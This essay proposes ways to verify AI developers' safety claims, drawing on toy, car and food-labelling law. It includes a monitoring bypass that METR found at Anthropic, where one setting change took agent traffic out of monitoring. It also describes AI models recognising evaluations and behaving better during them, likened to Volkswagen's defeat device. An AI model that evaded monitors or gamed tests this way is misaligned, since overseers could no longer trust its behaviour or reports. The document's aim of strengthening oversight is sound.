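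Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in August 2008. Makers and importers of children's products still certify the products themselves, but they must now have them tested by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts and base the certificate on the results. The act also cut the lead limit for paint from 600 ppm to 90 ppm and raised the maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations from about $1.8 million to $15 million.

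The commission counted 172 toy recalls in fiscal year 2008 and 34 in 2011. Recalls over lead fell from 19 to 4, even though the limits had become stricter. It is hard to tell what caused these declines, because Congress had changed several things at once and the commission was also inspecting more toys at ports. The 2008 figure was also unusually high because companies were still checking their stock after the scandal. Outside testing of paint became compulsory in December 2008, but the commission postponed several other tests, including those for lead in the toy's material, until the end of 2011.

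The main complaint came from small businesses. A large company can spread the cost of a test over 100,000 identical toys, but a carpenter who makes 50 wooden trains can't. The commission exempted materials that contain almost no lead, such as untreated wood, and in 2011 Congress relaxed some of the testing rules for very small makers.

The toy law worked as well as it did partly because lead is easy to test for. A compulsory test for catastrophic AI risk would start without that advantage.

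### Cars

Car makers still certify their own vehicles. In the mid-1960s, about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads. The lawyer Ralph Nader argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* that manufacturers were neglecting safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise before a Senate committee in 1966. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act later that year.

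Under that act, the government writes safety standards, many of which specify the test, and the manufacturer certifies that each car meets them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve cars before sale. It buys some cars from dealers, crashes or otherwise tests them, and can order a recall if a car breaks a standard or has a dangerous defect. The manufacturer must then repair the car for free. FDA has no comparable power over most false gluten-free labels, and California has none over AI models under SB 53.

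U.S. traffic deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to about 1.1 in 2019. Seat-belt laws, better roads and less drunk driving account for much of the decline, so we can't use it to measure how well carmakers' self-certification works. It does suggest that an industry can become much safer without government approval of each product, if the standards are specific and the regulator can inspect products and recall unsafe ones.

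The system has also failed badly. Some General Motors employees knew for about a decade that an ignition switch could turn off the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving. NHTSA received complaints and twice decided not to open a formal investigation. The company recalled about 2.6 million cars over the switch in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

NHTSA fined General Motors $35 million, the maximum at the time, which was about two hours of the company's revenue. Congress tripled the cap to $105 million the next year. The company also paid $900 million to settle a criminal case and almost $600 million to victims. As with SB 53, the regulator's fine was a small part of the total. The victims could collect because the company was rich and investigators could trace the deaths to one part. But the prospect of those payments didn't prompt an earlier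 recall, perhaps because the people who knew about the switch didn't expect anyone to connect it with the crashes.

For exhaust emissions, by contrast, a manufacturer needs a certificate from EPA before it can sell a car. Volkswagen obtained these certificates for about half a million diesel cars whose software recognised the official test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess pollution by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and the scandal became public in 2015. An AI model that behaves better when it recognises an evaluation could pass a compulsory safety test in the same way, even if its developer, unlike Volkswagen, never intended it to cheat.

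## What would a gluten-free-style rule for AI claims need?

Outsiders can test some AI safety claims cheaply but can barely test others, so a rule modelled on FDA's would have to treat them differently. Developers would still write their own claims and publish them without approval. The state would define a few claims precisely enough for a laboratory to check, require records for the rest, and give somebody the power to test, inspect and intervene. Several governments have parts of this system, but none has all of it.

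### Definitions for a few narrow claims

Each developer sets its own danger thresholds under SB 53, whereas FDA gave "gluten-free" a single meaning. An AI regulator could likewise define a few terms, such as a refusal rate on a set of harmful requests or a cheating rate on a set of office tasks. It could also define "tested by outside experts", with a minimum number of days and a rule on who counts as an outsider. Developers would not have to use these terms, but any that did would have to meet the definitions.

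No US state defines AI safety claims this way. The closest provision is in the version of the Illinois bill that the state Senate passed. It requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". That would help a tester collect claims from many system cards, but it wouldn't make the claims comparable.

The FDA published its definition nine years after Congress asked for one, which would be far too slow for AI. A legislature could avoid some of the delay by putting the types of claim in the statute and letting an agency replace the test questions every few months.

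Most safety claims that developers want to make would not fit such a definition. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's specific claims. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, is now assessing four claims at OpenAI. One is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert control, and another is that models have not tried to subvert it during internal use. Both are much more precise than "our models are safe", but no fixed set of questions can settle them.

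### Liability for honest mistakes

SB 53's good-faith exemption should not apply to the defined claims. Before publishing a number, a developer can run the test or pay a laboratory to do it, so honest mistakes are fairly easy to avoid. The exemption makes more sense for a broad judgement about catastrophe, where a careful company may still be wrong.

Good faith could still affect the penalty. A company that made an honest mistake might only have to correct the claim, while one that knew its figure was false would also pay a large penalty. Both would have to make the correction within a few days of learning that the claim was wrong, a duty that SB 53 does not expressly impose.

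Food law and California's Unfair Competition Law already work roughly like this, but the AI acts in California and Illinois both keep the exemption.

### Records for claims that nobody can test

If a developer claims that it monitors its research agents at all times, it should have to keep evidence for the claim, as a soy sauce maker must when it labels its sauce gluten-free. Without adequate records, the claim would be unlawful even if it were true.

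The choice of records matters a great deal. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the systems that monitor its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one flaw that METR found. The monitoring covered only traffic that Anthropic's software labelled as coming from Claude Code, its programming agent, so changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and removed it from monitoring.

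The developer would need to keep raw logs of what its agents did, because unmonitored traffic produces no alerts. It would also need to record which activity the monitors covered and how staff dealt with each alert. SB 53's record-keeping duty covers only the documents that companies publish. The Illinois bill also covers full audit reports, which a company must keep while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, but it does not cover raw logs.

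### An authority that can test and inspect

Someone must be able to test a model or read those logs without the developer's consent. The European Commission can already test models, but US federal testers need consent, and SB 53 gives California no such power.

The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues calls SB 53's approach "trust but verify", meaning that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. That describes the law's aim well, but its provisions for checking are weak. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations able to do the checking.

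Charnock and colleagues list nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing among the industries that have on-site inspection. An AI inspector would need to examine internal models as well as released ones, and some visits should be unannounced. The Illinois bill includes a usable way to pay for this, since it charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the act. If the state collected the money and hired the testers, developers would fund the checks without choosing who did them.

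### Complaints, incidents and the power to stop

An agency can't test everything, so it needs people to tell it where to look. Illinois will let members of the public report critical safety incidents, as California does. Under the Illinois bill, officials must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review reports from the public. Both states also define incidents so narrowly that the attack on Hugging Face probably didn't qualify. A better channel would accept any evidence that a published claim is false and any report of an escape from a test environment, even if nobody was hurt. Ziosi and colleagues also want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents.

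The agency should then publish a notice that names the model and version, not just the anonymised totals planned in California and Illinois.

Finally, the agency would need the power to halt claims, models and internal experiments. Officials could quickly order a developer to withdraw a claim, because a mistaken order would do little damage. An order to withdraw a model could interrupt thousands of businesses, so it should require evidence that serious harm is likely, with a prompt hearing before a judge. The agency could also order a developer to pause internal experiments until it repaired its sandbox.

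Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. California's attorney general has to ask a court to act. In Illinois, a large developer may not operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence, because the statement covers ownership and contact details and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

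### A refusal rate, from wording to enforcement

Suppose a developer publishes this claim about a hypothetical model: "Version 4.1 refuses at least 99 percent of weapons requests in the state test, on a single attempt, at default settings."

The regulation would have to settle what each part means:

- The claim covers version 4.1 alone. If the developer changes the model or its safeguards, the claim doesn't carry over, and the agency can ask for access to the old version for two years.
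- The state test is a pool of 20,000 requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The agency publishes 500 as examples, keeps the rest secret and regularly adds new ones.
- A refusal is an answer that contains none of the useful steps on the agency's list. A model that apologises and then gives the recipe has failed.
- A single attempt means one message with no follow-up. A developer that wanted to claim more could use a separate definition for ten attempts at the same request.

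A model could pass by refusing every question about chemistry, so the developer would also have to publish how often the model refuses harmless questions from the same fields.

The rule would not require the developer to test, but a careful one would pay a laboratory with access to the secret pool to run perhaps 2,000 requests. If there were no more than 12 failures, the developer could be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 percent.

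The agency would later run its own 2,000 requests through ordinary paid accounts, much as NHTSA buys the cars it tests from dealers. It would spread the requests across many accounts and mix them with harmless questions, because a developer that recognised the test could tighten its safeguards for those accounts alone. The regulation would also need to specify how to count the remaining requests if the developer blocks an account partway through. It may be fair to count them as refusals if the developer blocks ordinary customers for the same behaviour, since real attackers get blocked too.

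| Failures in 2,000 requests | What the result means | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | It is consistent with the claim | Nothing |
| 21 to 31 | The model is over the limit in this sample, perhaps by chance | Runs 10,000 more requests and finds the claim false at 125 failures |
| 32 or more | A model that met the claim would do this less than once in 100 tests | Finds the claim false |

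If the model's true failure rate were 1.5 percent, the first stage alone would show the claim to be false in only about 38 percent of tests. Adding the second stage raises that to about 95 percent. A model exactly at the limit would fail the whole procedure about one time in 80. These figures assume that the requests are a random sample from the pool and that failures are independent, which is only roughly true.

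Specialists would read every apparent failure, because a software grader that wrongly marked 0.5 percent of answers as harmful would add ten false failures to each test of 2,000. The agency would then send the answers to the developer, which might have five working days to dispute the grading, correct the claim or show that it had restored the safeguards. If the agency confirmed its finding, it would publish the result with the model's version number. The developer would be liable even if its own laboratory had found only eight failures, but that result would be a strong reason for a small penalty. The agency would seek to withdraw the model only if the answers could give real help to someone making a weapon.

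### Who checks developers now

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. People in the industry call this embedded assessment. It is mainly relevant to claims that need records, because the evaluators have access to internal models, logs and staff.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first continuing arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access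 and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research has a team of six there for four months. It will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which the model earns rewards for good results. It also intends to test the monitoring.
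- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models. It will publish some findings, but OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience.

The terms differ between companies, and Illinois has its own for the auditors it will require from 2028:

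| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Auditor in Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | Anthropic | OpenAI | The developer |
| What may it see? | Internal systems and information, with access like an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and staff | Whatever it reasonably needs to check compliance with the act |
| What may it publish? | Its own reports | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limits | The developer publishes the report |
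| What may the company remove? | Non-public information, though METR may disclose that it did so | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details |

METR's first two reports under the Anthropic arrangement are dated 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic chose METR as its checker, and METR still published a partial disagreement with the company, which is a point in favour of the arrangement.

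The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning and have to trust METR much as a shopper trusts a certifier's seal.

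Redactions don't have to be so heavy. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Research methods are probably more valuable to a competitor than evidence of misbehaviour, which may explain the difference.

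The most troubling restriction at OpenAI is that Apollo may not publish information from a conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's account of these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but an employee's remark may be the only clue that a monitor isn't working. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls this freedom to explain the limits of its work essential.

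OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. The principles it issued in September included time to fix problems before results are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is normal for security flaws, though a regulator would want a firm deadline.

Many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of what Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge, but he welcomes the assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

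Charnock and colleagues propose stronger terms. Evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information and would have to publish a plan for dealing with the evaluators' recommendations. Unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and the most serious ones eventually to government. These terms would make the present arrangements much more useful, but an evaluator who found a false claim would still depend on someone else to penalise it.

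### Objections

Companies might respond to strict liability by making vaguer claims. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish their risk assessments, so they couldn't say nothing, but they might replace "refuses 99 percent" with "has strong safeguards". FDA's rule covers "no gluten" as well as "gluten-free", and an AI rule could similarly cover any percentage that describes refusals of weapons requests, but it couldn't do much about words like "strong". Buyers could still ask why a company offers an adjective when its competitors offer a number, though a voluntary label can't create much more pressure than that.

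A legal definition may also keep a poor test in use. FDA's limit has stayed the same since 2013, but an AI test could become useless within a year if models train on similar questions or learn to recognise it. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which references to being evaluated appeared in the model's written reasoning 2 percent of the time early in one stage of training and more than 20 percent later. The best remedy is probably for each definition to expire after a set period, such as 18 months, unless the agency renews it. The drawback is that nobody could compare this year's refusal rates with those from a few years ago.

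The companies choose their checkers, and those checkers may be lenient. Even under the Illinois rules on auditors' financial interests, a developer can hire a different auditor the next year. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, and its employees' social ties to AI companies would disqualify many of them under the rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties of this kind and that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees.

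The point about authority is the strongest of these, since Anthropic can end the arrangement. The evidence on leniency is more favourable to METR, which found flaws in Anthropic's monitoring and publicly disputed its early warning threshold. Strict independence rules would also exclude many of the people able to do the work. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since moved to Anthropic, an adviser has gone to OpenAI, and another contributor now works for the California office that receives incident reports. A regulator could deal with some of this by assigning auditors itself and having a second team repeat a sample of their work. The GF Blends case, in which the supplier's flour carried a gluten-free certification, is a good reason to repeat even an honest checker's work.

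Compulsory tests would burden small developers more than this rule would. A start-up that made no defined claim would pay nothing, and the refusal test needs only a few thousand short requests and some expert grading. Logs, inspections and embedded assessors require far more money and staff time, so those duties could apply only to developers above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. Smaller companies should still have to make truthful claims. Exempting them from the other duties is a compromise, because a small company can train a dangerous model.

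The hardest objection to answer is that people will read too much into a narrow claim. Someone who sees "refuses 99 percent of weapons requests" may conclude that the model is safe, though the figure doesn't cover hacking or an attacker who tries 50 times. Gluten-free labels have a milder form of this problem, since some patients take them to mean no gluten at all. The rule could ban seals and general phrases such as "certified safe", and require the number of attempts and the type of request in the same sentence as the percentage. It could also require developers to state what the test left out, similar to the warning on gluten-reduced beer. Many readers will ignore that statement, so an agency should ask a sample of buyers what they think a phrase means before approving it.

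### The case for leaving it to developers

The best argument for self-declaration is that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies choose their methods and publish the results, which gives legislators evidence for later laws. A state that fixed its definitions now would get comparable numbers sooner, but those numbers might measure the wrong things.

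Developers also know their own systems best. METR said some of the flaws it found at Anthropic would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific technical knowledge of the company's infrastructure. An inspector using a checklist on a one-day visit would probably have missed them. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, so if every claim needed approval, releases would have to wait for a few dozen people to review them. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

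Self-declaration also makes developers responsible for defending their own claims, as they should be. If a regulator had approved the model, the developer could blame the regulator when something went wrong.

These are good reasons to let developers write their claims and choose how to support them, as the rule described here would, but weaker reasons to let developers do all the checking. Anthropic knew far more than METR about its own monitoring, yet in three weeks one outsider found flaws the company had missed. Investigators with less access did worse. When METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the attack on Hugging Face, they had six days at OpenAI, could not question the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.
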